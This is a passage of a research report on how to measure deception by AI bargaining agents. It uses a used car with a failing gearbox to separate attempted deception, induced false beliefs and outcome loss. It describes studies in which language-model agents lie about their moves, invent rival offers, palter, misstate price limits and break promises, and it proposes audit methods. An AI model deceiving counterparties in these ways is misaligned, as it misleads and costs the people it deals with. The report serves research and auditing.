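# Attempted and successful deception in bargaining by AI agents: what to measure and how

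## Background: bargaining, private information and deception

Bargaining is the back-and-forth through which two parties settle the terms of a deal, usually its price. Each side typically knows things the other does not, such as the condition of the goods or the worst offer it would still accept, and can get better terms by keeping the other misinformed. "Deception" in bargaining may mean the attempt to misinform, the success of that attempt or the damage that follows. This ambiguity makes it harder to measure deception by AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks over many steps and now bargain for people and firms.

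Some of these agents bargain with people. In July 2025 CarEdge, an American car-buying service, launched an agent that contacts dealers from its own e-mail address and phone number and haggles for the customer. The company said that more than 2,000 customers had paid for it within two months (Smith, 2025, *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*). Dealers use bargaining software too, and Hughes's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026) describes a dealer that found its own chatbot's offer too generous and revoked it. Other agents bargain with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. They struck 186 deals in the market whose deals counted, and no employee approved a deal before it closed. By October 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how an agent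 should press its client's case, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), which relayed the same report, said the company was also considering how wary an agent should be of the other side's AI.

### A used car with a failing gearbox

Suppose a seller uses an AI agent to sell a used car with a failing gearbox. The seller has told the agent about the gearbox and the lowest price it can accept. The buyer doesn't know either of these things.

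The seller is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation for whom it bargains. The buyer is the *counterparty*, the other party, whom the agent may try to mislead. If the buyer also uses an agent, that agent reads the messages and forms beliefs from them, but the buyer bears any resulting loss.

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the talks fail. The negotiation literature calls the best one a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Here, a trade-in dealer who has already inspected the car will pay the seller $6,000 for it, so the seller's *reservation price*, the worst price a party would still accept, is $6,000. The buyer's outside option is a similar car across town, with a sound gearbox, for $9,000. A buyer who thinks this car's gearbox is also sound would pay up to $9,000. A new gearbox costs $2,000, so a buyer who knew about the fault would pay at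 most $7,000. The fault is a *material fact*, meaning one that would change the price, or the decision to deal at all, if the counterparty knew it.

The *surplus* is the gap between the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum. When both sides know about the fault, it is $7,000 − $6,000 = $1,000, and any price inside that gap leaves both better off than walking away. The price they agree on depends on skill, patience and luck. The usual reference point is the midpoint, which for a simple price negotiation between equally placed parties is the "Nash bargaining solution". Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, illustrate it with a bag of rice: a seller who could get $1.00 elsewhere and a buyer who could pay $2.00 elsewhere agree on $1.50. For the car, the midpoint is $6,500. At that price, the seller gets $500 more than the trade-in offer, and the buyer pays $500 less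 than the $7,000 the car is worth to them.

If the buyer believes that the gearbox is sound, the gap appears to run from $6,000 to $9,000, and the midpoint rises to $7,500. The seller gains $1,500. The buyer pays $7,500 for a car worth $7,000 to them and ends up $500 worse off than if they had walked away. The two results still add up to $1,000, because the false belief created no value. It moved $1,000 from the buyer to the seller and led to a deal that an informed buyer would have refused.

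Published studies define "surplus" differently. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models play out business-school negotiations, uses "surplus" for one party's gain over its outside option and "total pie" for the sum of the two gains. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "surplus" for the whole gap, as this report does. A loss of "half the surplus" can therefore mean different amounts of money in different papers.

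The seller's agent holds two secrets. One concerns the car's gearbox, which a mechanic could check. The other is the seller's $6,000 limit, which the buyer has almost no way to check. The buyer also has a limit to hide. Economic theory predicts that such secrets cause problems even when nobody lies. As Miceli-Barone and colleagues summarise it, a side that alone knows both limits should be able to take most of the surplus, and when both limits are private, no voluntary scheme that rewards truthful reports can guarantee every worthwhile trade. Two parties who each hold out for more may fail to reach a deal that would have suited both. A lopsided price or a failed negotiation is therefore weak evidence of deception by itself.

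### From what the agent knows to what the buyer pays

Between the agent's knowledge of the gearbox and the buyer's overpayment lie several events, and the word "deception" runs them together:

1. The speaker knows the truth.
2. The speaker says something misleading, or leaves something out.
3. The counterparty's belief moves away from the truth, or a false belief stays in place.
4. The counterparty becomes suspicious, or does not.
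5. The deal changes, in its price or in whether it happens at all.

People disagree about which of these events makes an act deceptive, and the car example shows how easily one can happen without the others. Applied to software, "knows" and "believes" are shorthand; Miceli-Barone and colleagues ask readers to take such terms as metaphors.

If the seller never mentioned the gearbox to the agent, the agent may write "the gearbox is fine" without knowing that this is false. The buyer ends up with the same wrong belief and the same $7,500 bill as if the agent had lied, but the agent did not set out to mislead anyone. An agent may also know about the fault and stay silent. Whether that silence is wrong depends on the rules in force. American lawyers must be truthful when they negotiate for a client, but under Washington Courts' *RPC 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985) they generally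 have no duty to volunteer relevant facts to the other side. A buyer who assumed from the start that the gearbox was sound may lose the same amount whether the agent lies or stays silent.

A lie can also fail outright. The agent writes that the gearbox is perfect, but the buyer has driven the car and heard it grind. The buyer's belief doesn't change, they bargain as they would have anyway, and the car sells for $6,500. The agent attempted deception and gained nothing. A failed lie can still change the outcome, because a buyer who catches it may wonder what else is wrong with the car and buy the one across town. Both sides then miss out on the $500 that an honest sale would have brought them.

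A buyer can also believe a lie and lose nothing by it. Another buyer wants the car for its engine and body panels and will scrap the gearbox whatever its state, so the car is worth $7,000 to them either way. They believe the agent's claim that the gears change smoothly and pay $6,500, the same price they would have paid had the agent told the truth. The false belief costs them nothing because the gearbox's condition, which can be material to other buyers, is not material to them.

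The agent can create the costly belief without saying anything false. It might say, "The car had a full service in March, and last weekend it did two hundred miles without stopping." Both statements may be true, but the agent chose them because a buyer will tend to conclude that the gearbox is sound. Misleading someone with true statements is called *paltering*, and checking each line of the transcript for false statements would not detect it. For lawyers, the commentary in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* treats partly true but misleading statements as a form of misrepresentation, along with omissions that amount to a false statement.

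A buyer can detect a lie without acting on it, and can suspect one when there is none. One buyer may be fairly sure that the agent is lying about the gearbox and still pay $7,500, because their old car broke down on Friday and they start a new job on Monday. Another may distrust an agent that is telling the truth about a good car and walk away from a good deal, in which case suspicion changes the outcome without any deception.

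A buyer can also get a poor result without being deceived. Suppose the seller's agent discloses the gearbox problem in its first message and then bargains better, so that the buyer pays $6,950 and keeps $50 of the $1,000. Something like this happened in Project Deal, where the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and for $65 when a stronger one did. In the $65 sale, the seller's agent had said at the outset that the bike needed work.

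### Why bargaining is a hard case

In bargaining, listeners often expect false statements of fact that would breach their expectations in many other settings. Todd, writing for the bar association of the District of Columbia, describes negotiation for a client as posturing that often involves "some level of deception". The American Bar Association's model rule forbids a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact. Its official commentary, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”*, excludes much of the usual haggling because, by convention, estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about what settlement it would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact.

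This idea of a material fact is narrower than the one the car example began with. A buyer who learned of the seller's $6,000 limit would bid lower, so the limit is material in the ordinary sense. Lawyers don't count it as material because nobody is supposed to rely on what the other side says about it. Not everyone who measures deception follows the lawyers. Zhu and colleagues count a false claim about one's own price range as a lie.

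The convention makes sense because if every seller says "that's my lowest price" whatever the true limit, the buyer learns nothing about the limit from hearing it, and an experienced buyer ignores it. Such claims are common when price is the only term being negotiated because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, most persuasion then has to rest on stories that the other side cannot check, about costs, urgency or offers from elsewhere. But discounting these claims works only when both parties do it. Suppose the agent has disclosed the gearbox and then claims that its client will take no less than $6,900. An experienced buyer ignores the claim and settles at $6,500. A first-time buyer who takes it literally sees a gap of only $100, from $6,900 to $7,000, and splits it at $6,950, paying $450 more because of a routine bluff.

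Claims about the gearbox fall somewhere between an empty formula and a trusted report, and how much they move a buyer depends on how often sellers lie. Suppose that three in ten cars of this type have a failing gearbox and that the buyer knows this. Before anyone mentions the subject, the buyer weighs the $2,000 repair by its probability and would pay up to $8,400, for a midpoint of $7,200. Then the agent writes that the gearbox is sound. Every seller of a sound car says that. If nine in ten sellers of failing ones say it too, the chance that this gearbox is failing, given the assurance, is

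0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%,

barely below the 30% the buyer started from, and the midpoint rises by about $22. If only one in ten sellers of failing cars would lie, the chance drops to about 4% and the midpoint rises by about $259. The agent's knowledge and its words are the same in both markets, and the lie moves the price roughly twelve times as far in the more honest one.

The harm to the buyer is about $722, not the $22. An honest agent would have disclosed the fault, and the buyer would have paid $6,500. After the routine assurance, the buyer pays about $7,222, even though they half expected the assurance and hardly believed it.

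## Deciding what to count: attempts, false beliefs or losses

A seller's agent that gives the routine assurance about a failing gearbox tells one lie. The lie moves the buyer's estimate of a fault from 30% to about 28%, and the buyer pays about $722 more than they would have paid an honest agent. A study could record this sale as one deception, as next to none or as $722 worth, depending on which of these quantities it counts:

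- *Attempted deception* is a statement, omission or other act meant to give the counterparty a false belief, whether or not it works.
- *Induced false belief* is a belief that moved away from the truth, or stayed false, because of what the speaker did.
- *Outcome loss* is how much worse the counterparty did than it would have done had the speaker been honest.

As the car sale showed, any of these can occur without the others.

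### What "lie" and "deceive" mean

English distinguishes attempted from successful deception with the verbs "lie" and "deceive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives traditional definitions of both. To lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that this person believe it. To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. An agent can therefore lie to a buyer without deceiving them if the buyer doesn't believe its claim.

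On this definition, a lie need not be false. The encyclopedia's example is a story by Sartre in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade is in the cemetery. Similarly, an agent whose client has reported a failing gearbox lies when it calls the gearbox sound, even if a mechanic later finds that the gearbox is fine. Counting lies therefore requires comparing each statement with what the speaker believed, as well as with the actual condition of the car.

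Philosophers disagree about how much "deceive" covers. According to the encyclopedia, Carson includes keeping an existing false belief alive, while Chisholm and Feehan also include letting someone go on believing a falsehood, even by accident. This choice changes the measured effect of the routine assurance. The lie shifted the buyer's estimate of a fault by about 2 percentage points from what it was before the message, but left it about 72 points below what it would have been after an honest disclosure. Saying nothing would also have revealed the fault, because every seller of a sound car in that market vouches for the gearbox, so silence is not a neutral baseline. Outcome loss is already measured against an honest speaker, and measuring beliefs the same way keeps the two comparable.

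Researchers often use "deception" to mean the attempt alone. Masip and colleagues' 2004 psychological definition covers any deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief the communicator considers false, "whether successful or not". Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, adapted it to language models, and their test has no listener who could be deceived. Sixteen models answered yes-or-no puzzles about whether a chain of contacts links two people. One score measured how strongly a model favoured one kind of answer, as a sign of intention. The other measured how often a model got a hard question wrong but a simpler question about the same facts right, as a sign that the wrong answer contradicted the model's own belief. Wu and colleagues accept that either score alone could have an innocent explanation, but they treat high scores on both as strong evidence of deception.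 High scores on both seem weaker evidence than that, since a model that loses track of long chains and then falls back on a default answer would also produce them.

"Intention" is an awkward word for software, and some researchers leave it out. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, borrow a test from research on animal signals. By this test, a message is deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and misleading the receiver could benefit the sender. An agent whose client never mentioned the gearbox would not count as deceptive, because no information available to it contradicted its claim.

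### Counting attempts

The argument for counting attempts is that they reveal the agent's disposition to deceive. If an agent selling a car sends the same false message for the same reason to a mechanic and to someone who has never owned a car, an auditor who wants to predict what it will send to the next buyer should score both messages alike, even if only the second buyer believes it.

Taylor and Bergen's experiment includes a case in which an attempt to deceive cannot succeed. Language models played a two-option game against another player and could write a message about their own move. In the baseline, the model moved, then wrote its message, and then the other player moved. In one variant, the other player had already moved, so the message could not affect the outcome. Llama 3 70b, an open-weight model from 2024, misstated its move in 71 of 144 baseline trials and in 25 of 144 trials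 of this variant. A measure based on success would count none of those 25.

It is less clear that those 25 were attempts. They may reflect a habit of misleading opponents, or they may be slips. The same model also misstated its move in 32 of 144 trials of a game in which both players received nothing whatever they did. Misstating the move could not benefit the model in either condition, so the misstatements were not deceptive under Taylor and Bergen's definition. Taylor and Bergen counted them anyway, because their labelling only compared the message with the move. GPT-4 Turbo's results are easier to interpret, because it misstated its move 23 times in the baseline, never when the message came too late and once in the game without payoffs. An attempt count is much more informative when the study also includes a condition in which deception cannot benefit the model.

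The listener can still affect the attempt rate. A buyer who asks directly about the gearbox forces the agent to disclose, lie or dodge. Two models' attempt rates are comparable only if their counterparties ask similar questions.

Routine price talk is the main difficulty for this measure. An agent that tells every buyer "my client can't go any lower" could rank as the worst liar without misleading anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Carson's example of two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their limits, each knowing that the other does the same. Carson holds that neither is lying, because neither guarantees the truth of what they say. Sorensen, whose view the encyclopedia also discusses, would call such a claim a bald-faced lie.

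Attempted deception requires an act *meant* to give a false belief, so a bluff that the speaker expects nobody to believe is not an attempt. The objection therefore applies to studies that count every false sentence. But under this definition, the false statements of an agent with a bad enough reputation would not count as attempts, because the agent would not expect anyone to believe them. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem for Carson's view, under which a notorious liar could no longer lie to people who distrust them.

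Not everyone shares the convention. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* defends false price limits when neither side invites the other to trust them, but condemns a dealer's lie about airbags because the buyer is invited to trust statements about safety. It also warns that Scandinavian buyers may expect more candour about price than Americans do, and that people may trust a chatbot on every subject, including price. The first-time buyer who paid $450 too much because of a routine bluff had not learned the convention either. A study can avoid settling the ethics by counting false claims about price limits separately from false claims about the goods, so that readers who think bluffing is harmless can ignore the first number.

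### Counting false beliefs

A belief measure detects paltering, such as the seller's agent's remarks about the March service and the two-hundred-mile drive. Offers can mislead in the same way. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* quotes a 2017 report by Lewis and colleagues on Facebook's negotiation models, which feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them so they could later "compromise" by conceding it. One published metric, belief misalignment, measures how far an AI listener's beliefs end up from the truth, however the listener was misled.

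A belief measure also leaves out bluffs that nobody believes. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* shows why such bluffs persist, using an economic model called signal jamming. Suppose a buyer's estimate of a car's value puts weight *w* on the word of the seller's agent and 1 − *w* on other information. Each extra dollar of exaggeration then raises the estimate by *w* dollars. It also has an expected cost to the seller, for instance in reputation, and this marginal cost rises as the exaggeration grows. The agent gains by exaggerating up to the point where the marginal cost equals *w*. Buyers who know the market can work out how much exaggeration to expect and subtract it, so their estimates are correct even though every seller exaggerates. An attempt measure would count deception in every sale in this market, while a belief measure would count none.

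The result depends on buyers knowing how much to subtract and on all sellers facing the same costs. In the gearbox example, buyers know how often sellers lie but can't tell which cars are failing, so their beliefs are right on average but badly wrong about individual cars. A study that averages beliefs over good and bad cars could miss these errors altogether.

True statements can also leave people with false beliefs. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* describes a dealer who truthfully says that $32,000 is the lowest possible price. The buyer, used to discounting such claims, takes it for an opening position, offers $26,000 and finally leaves, feeling slighted. A measure based only on the buyer's mistaken belief would count this honest dealer as a deceiver. Comparing the dealer with an honest speaker avoids this error, because an honest speaker would have said the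 same thing, so the difference is zero.

Another objection to a success measure is that an agent that lies often can get a low score because few buyers believe it. Suppose two agents each sell 100 cars with failing gearboxes. One lies in 80 of the sales and convinces 10 buyers, while the other lies in 12 and also convinces 10. Their *attempt rates*, the share of negotiations that contain attempted deception, are 80% and 12%. Their *conditional success rates*, the share of attempts that succeed, are 12.5% and about 83%. Multiplying the two rates gives the *overall success rate*, the share of all negotiations in which an attempt succeeds, which is 10% for both agents.

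If harm means being misled, the two agents were equally harmful to the buyers in the study. But the 10% may be a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere. The clumsy agent may have met unusually wary buyers, and its other 70 lies could start to work on more trusting ones. Its low success rate depends on the buyers as much as on the agent, so people would need the attempt rate to see this risk.

### Counting losses

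Losses are measured in money, so they can be compared in ways that attempts and false beliefs can't. A lie about the gearbox that costs a buyer $1,000 matters more than a lie about the floor mats that costs $20, even if both buyers were equally convinced. Losses also include good deals that collapse because the buyer caught the agent lying about something else.

Price alone is a poor measure of these losses. The buyer who pays $6,950 after full disclosure does $450 worse than the midpoint, although nobody has misled them. Outcome loss compares the result with what the same agent would have achieved honestly, so it does not count the effect of good bargaining as a loss from deception. Because that honest negotiation did not take place, the comparison is only as good as the evidence about how it would have gone.

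A lie can benefit the person who believes it. Suppose the agent discloses the gearbox fault but invents a rival buyer who is about to arrive. Without the lie, the real buyer would have spent the weekend thinking it over and lost the car to someone else. Instead, they hurry and pay $6,500 for a car worth $7,000 to them. They gain $500, so their outcome loss is minus $500. But they still decided based on a lie, and many people would object if they found out.

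The same trick may push other buyers into overpaying, but the loss measure will show this in a larger study only if the losses outweigh the gains, because one buyer's lucky $500 gain cancels another's $500 loss in the average. For someone who objects to being misled at all, outcome loss is the wrong measure however many sales the study includes.

### What legal tests require

Lawmakers have defined deception differently for different purposes. Their tests give very different results for a failed lie, such as one told to a buyer who had already heard the gearbox grind.

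That buyer could not win damages for deceit at common law, because a claimant has to show that they relied on the false statement and suffered a loss as a result. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* compares reliance to trust and argues that buyers don't reasonably rely on what car dealers say about the lowest price they will accept, so a false price limit does not establish fraud.

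The criminal law of England, Wales and Northern Ireland requires much less. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain, cause someone a loss or expose someone to the risk of one. The representation can be "untrue or misleading", and the speaker need only know that it might be. This wording covers paltering as well as plain lies. According to the Act's explanatory notes (Home Office, 2006), the gain or loss need not happen. If someone misuses a credit card, for example, it does not matter whether the merchant is deceived. A person who told the failed lie about the gearbox dishonestly and for gain could therefore be guilty.

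The Act also covers false statements submitted to machines. The Home Office's example is a number typed into a chip-and-PIN terminal, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a lie that only the buyer's AI agent reads. Price bluffs are harder to classify, because the Act includes statements about a person's state of mind, and "my client won't accept less than $6,900" is one. The requirement of dishonesty presumably excludes ordinary haggling. According to the notes, dishonesty is judged by the standards of reasonable and honest people.

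Under the US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection test (FTC, 1983; restated in FTC, 2016), a deceptive practice must be *likely* to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, but it need not have misled anyone. The FTC looks at the overall impression and generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", because people who would have chosen differently have probably been harmed.

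This is in effect a measure of what a typical listener would believe, and researchers could copy it. They could show each message to a panel of typical buyers and record what those buyers conclude, rather than asking only the buyer who received it. The measure would then count the gearbox lie, even though it failed on a buyer who had driven the car, but not a claim that only a very unusual reader would misunderstand.

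The European Union's AI Act mixes all three measures. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Either an attempt or a result can meet the quoted condition. For the ban to apply, the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

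"Purposefully" suggests that the ban requires an intention to deceive, but the law firm Freshfields describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective *or effect* of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, counts sufficiently serious damage to financial interests as harm. It adds that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Overpaying by $1,000 for one used car might not be significant enough to count. The ban is a better fit for a system that misleads many buyers, or costs one buyer a great deal, than for a single failed lie.

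Rule 4.1, the professional-conduct rule on American lawyers' truthfulness, counts attempts. The version published by Washington Courts covers knowingly false statements, whether or not the other side believed them or lost money. The rule exempts price talk, but only within limits. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a specific, verifiable false claim, such as a misstated cost figure, goes beyond permissible posturing, and McGuireWoods (2000) notes that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits. In the car sale, "my client won't go below $6,900" would ordinarily be exempt. "The trade-in dealer has offered us $6,800" would probably not be, because the dealer offered $6,000 and someone could check. Researchers could use the same distinction to separate bluffs from lies about facts.

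### Matching the measure to the purpose

An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves should start with attempts, since a low success rate may only mean that the test buyers were wary. Someone protecting buyers needs to know which false beliefs buyers form and what those beliefs cost them. This person should take a misleading true statement as seriously as a lie, and can give little weight to a bluff that every buyer ignores.

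When the question is liability, the applicable law determines what to count. A fraud prosecutor may have to prove only a dishonest attempt made for gain, whereas a buyer claiming damages for deceit has to prove reliance and loss. Both need evidence about a particular sale, which a single "deception rate" doesn't provide.

The choice is least obvious in training, because the agent adapts to whatever the developer penalises. A penalty on false sentences does not cover paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. A penalty on false beliefs does, but if the simulated buyers are sceptical, most lies fail and go unpenalised, and the agent may keep lying when it deals with more trusting customers. A penalty on the buyer's losses, measured from the price alone, teaches the agent to bargain badly for its own client. Penalising attempts, including paltering, avoids the worst of these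 problems, and a separate check on what buyers believe can reveal misleading tactics that the penalty has missed.

| Purpose | Main measure | What to record alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | Attempt rate with a fixed set of counterparties | Price bluffs, counted separately |
| Protecting buyers | Induced false beliefs about material facts | Outcome loss, to show which beliefs cost most |
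| Assigning liability | Whatever the applicable legal test requires | Evidence for each element in the particular sale |
| Training an agent | Attempts, including paltering | Beliefs of buyers who were not part of the training |

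## Counting attempts in a negotiation transcript

A transcript shows what a seller's agent said about the gearbox but not what it knew, so an auditor counting attempts at deception first needs a record of the agent's knowledge. The auditor can then choose a unit to count, classify what the agent said or left out, and look for evidence that it meant to mislead.

### Establishing what the agent knew

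The record is a fact sheet listing everything the agent could have learned from its instructions, tools and incoming messages, and when it could have learned it. For the car, the sheet would include the failing gearbox, the March service, the two-hundred-mile drive, the seller's $6,000 limit and the trade-in dealer's $6,000 offer. Both the sheet and the agent's instructions should also specify which relevant things don't exist, such as other offers. Otherwise, when the agent writes "someone else has made an offer", nobody can tell whether it contradicted its information or filled a gap in it.

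In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), Shah, Agarwal and colleagues had four OpenAI models haggle over a house, each against a copy of itself. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000. o4-mini "fabricated" an outside option 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5% of the time, compared with 3% for people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment. According to the paper, each side's private information in the main experiment was a valuation of the house, with nothing about other offers. An agent that mentioned a rival buyer had therefore made one up, but it hadn't been told that there wasn't one. In a further set of scenarios, the models invented options more often when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of its neighbours. That pattern fits filling in missing details at least as well as it fits deliberate deception.

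Before scoring, the auditor then needs a *knowledge check*, a test of whether the agent knew the truth it later denied. The auditor gives the same model the same notes, leaves out the buyer and the pressure to sell, and asks, "What condition is the gearbox in?" If the model answers "failing" and later tells a buyer that the gearbox is sound, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. If it answers "sound" or "I don't know", the auditor leaves that sale out of the deception count and reports the exclusion. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies this kind of check to customer-service agents in its benchmark, *KnownLieBench*.

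One correct answer is weak evidence that a model knew the truth when it made a suspicious claim, because the model can answer the same question differently on another run, or lose track of a note during a long conversation. The auditor can address the first problem by repeating the question, and the second by copying the conversation as it stood just before the claim and questioning the copy. But the copy still has its sales instructions, so a wrong answer could mean that it forgot the note or that it is lying.

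Exclusions also complicate comparisons between models. If a weak model fails the check on 40 of 100 cars and a strong one fails on 2, their deception rates are calculated over different sets of cars. The auditor should compare the models on the cars where both passed.

The check covers only the facts it asks about. An agent may describe the gearbox correctly in the check and then falsely tell the buyer that a new clutch has been fitted. To judge whether it meant to mislead the buyer about the clutch, we need the evidence of intention discussed below.

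### Choosing the unit

The 7% figure for o4-mini may be a share of turns, since Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the strategy in every turn. The model's negotiations lasted 5.8 turns on average, so 100 negotiations would contain about 580 turns. If 7% of those turns contained an invented option, those roughly 41 turns could all have come from about 7 negotiations, or from 41 different ones.

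Whether we count deception by sale or by message can change which agent ranks as more deceptive. Suppose two agents each sell ten cars. One sends many messages in every sale and tells a single lie in eight of them. The other sends few messages, is honest in eight sales, and lies in every message of the other two. The first agent lies in more sales, but the second can lie in a larger share of its messages.

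| | Talkative agent | Terse agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations containing a lie | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Messages containing a lie | 8 of 200 (4%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Claims that are lies | 8 of 400 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The talkative agent is four times as deceptive as the terse one when we count attempts per negotiation, but a fifth as deceptive per message and a tenth as deceptive per claim.

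The whole negotiation is usually the best unit for an attempt rate, because a buyer wants to know the chance of being lied to during a sale, and an agent can't lower that chance by adding small talk. But this unit counts one minor lie about the floor mats the same as twenty lies about the gearbox. Schweitzer et al. (2005), in *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, noted that earlier negotiation research had generally recorded only whether deception occurred, and introduced a way to measure its magnitude too. An auditor can similarly report the number of distinct lies per negotiation, counting a repeated lie once, and the size in dollars of any lies about prices.

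The "deception density" of a negotiation can change while its deception rate hardly moves. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports both measures for agents that bid against each other. The deception rate was already above 0.84 when nobody had mentioned deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not help it win more often.

Longer negotiations give an agent more chances to lie, so the auditor should give every model the same limit on turns.

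### Classifying each claim

A coder, either a person or an *LLM judge* (a language model used to label transcripts), splits each message into claims and compares them with the fact sheet. Offers such as "Would you pay $7,400?" are not claims, because they contain no assertion about the car or the seller's limit.

| Type | Test | Example from the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the goods | Contradicts a fact the agent knew | "The gearbox is sound." |
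| Paltering | True statements that lead an ordinary buyer to a false conclusion | "It had a full service in March and did two hundred miles last weekend." |
| Omission | Leaves out a material fact that the situation called for | Lists the car's faults but leaves out the gearbox |
| False promise | The agent doesn't expect the promise to be kept when it makes it | "The seller will pay if the gearbox fails", after the seller has refused to |
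| Invented rival offer | The agent knew of no such offer | "The trade-in dealer has offered us $6,800." |
| False reservation price | Differs from the limit in the agent's instructions | "My client won't go below $6,900." |

A claim can belong to two types. For example, "I can't go below $6,800, because that's what the dealer offered" misstates both the limit and the rival offer. The coder should record both labels, but the negotiation still counts only once towards the attempt rate.

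The coder should total false price limits separately from the other types. A low total doesn't prove that the agent is honest, because an agent that reveals its true limit has little opportunity to lie about it. Shah and colleagues found that sellers run by three of their four models often revealed their limit early, despite instructions not to.

Promises are hard to classify as attempts at deception because an agent can break one it meant to keep. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do with what they did on the next turn. It found that 44% of their declarations were false without permission to lie, and 65% were false with permission. But this method counts an honest change of mind as a lie.

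Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to separate the two by recording a private plan before each announcement. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent privately wrote down its plan, announced an action to the others and then chose an action. The experiment produced about 126,000 observations, each of one agent in one round. Shi and colleagues called deception premeditated if an agent planned one action, announced another and then didn't do what it had announced.

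The distinction mattered a great deal in some games and hardly at all in others. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this experiment, gives the rates for each game. In the Diner's Dilemma, players order cheap or expensive meals and split the bill. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements, and nearly all of those breaks were premeditated. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. GPT-5.2 broke 29.2% of its announcements, but only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. Shi suggests that it often promised to volunteer and then backed out after others had volunteered too. Counting all broken promises in that game gives a rate of 29%, while counting only promises that were false when made gives about 1%.

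Paltering requires a judgment about what a listener will infer. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. During their negotiation, the recruiter truthfully tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Claire is likely to conclude that someone else could take the job.

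To code paltering, the coder writes down the false conclusion and judges whether an ordinary buyer would draw it. The auditor can also rerun the sale with a sound gearbox. If the agent says "the gearbox is sound" in that run but talks about the March service when the gearbox is failing, the change suggests that it chose its words to avoid the subject.

Omissions are even harder to count, because every negotiator leaves most things unsaid. A sensible rule is to count an omission only if the fact is material, the buyer doesn't know it, and something called for disclosing it, such as a question, a legal duty or a description of the car that would mislead without it. Under this rule, the seller's silence about the $6,000 limit doesn't count. Someone who thinks sellers should always volunteer serious faults can drop the last condition, but should say so, because the measured rate may rise sharply.

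Rules for counting deception in other settings may not transfer to bargaining. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an LLM judge sorted market traders' comments into truthful revelation, withholding and lying, and the analysis treated these as steps on one scale. On that scale, a seller who keeps a price limit private would score as partly dishonest.

### Looking for evidence of intention

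An agent can pass the knowledge check and make a false statement without meaning to deceive anyone. If the auditor has access to the agent's private reasoning, that is the most direct evidence of intention. For example, a plan that reads "tell the buyer the gearbox is fine, or they'll want $2,000 off" leaves little doubt that the agent meant to deceive.

But such plans are generated text and may not reflect what caused the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues therefore describe their premeditation rates as self-reported. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) likewise warns against treating private logs as direct access to a stable psychological state.

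Asking for a plan can also affect the result. *When Agents Lie* asked each agent to plan what it would do and what it would say in public, then showed it that plan when it made its announcement and again when it acted. This probably made its actions match its plan more often. Shi's one-shot games had no planning stage, and the researchers assigned the announcements. For most broken promises in those games, the agent's reasoning showed little or no sign that it had noticed the break. The absence of a written plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent wasn't trying to deceive.

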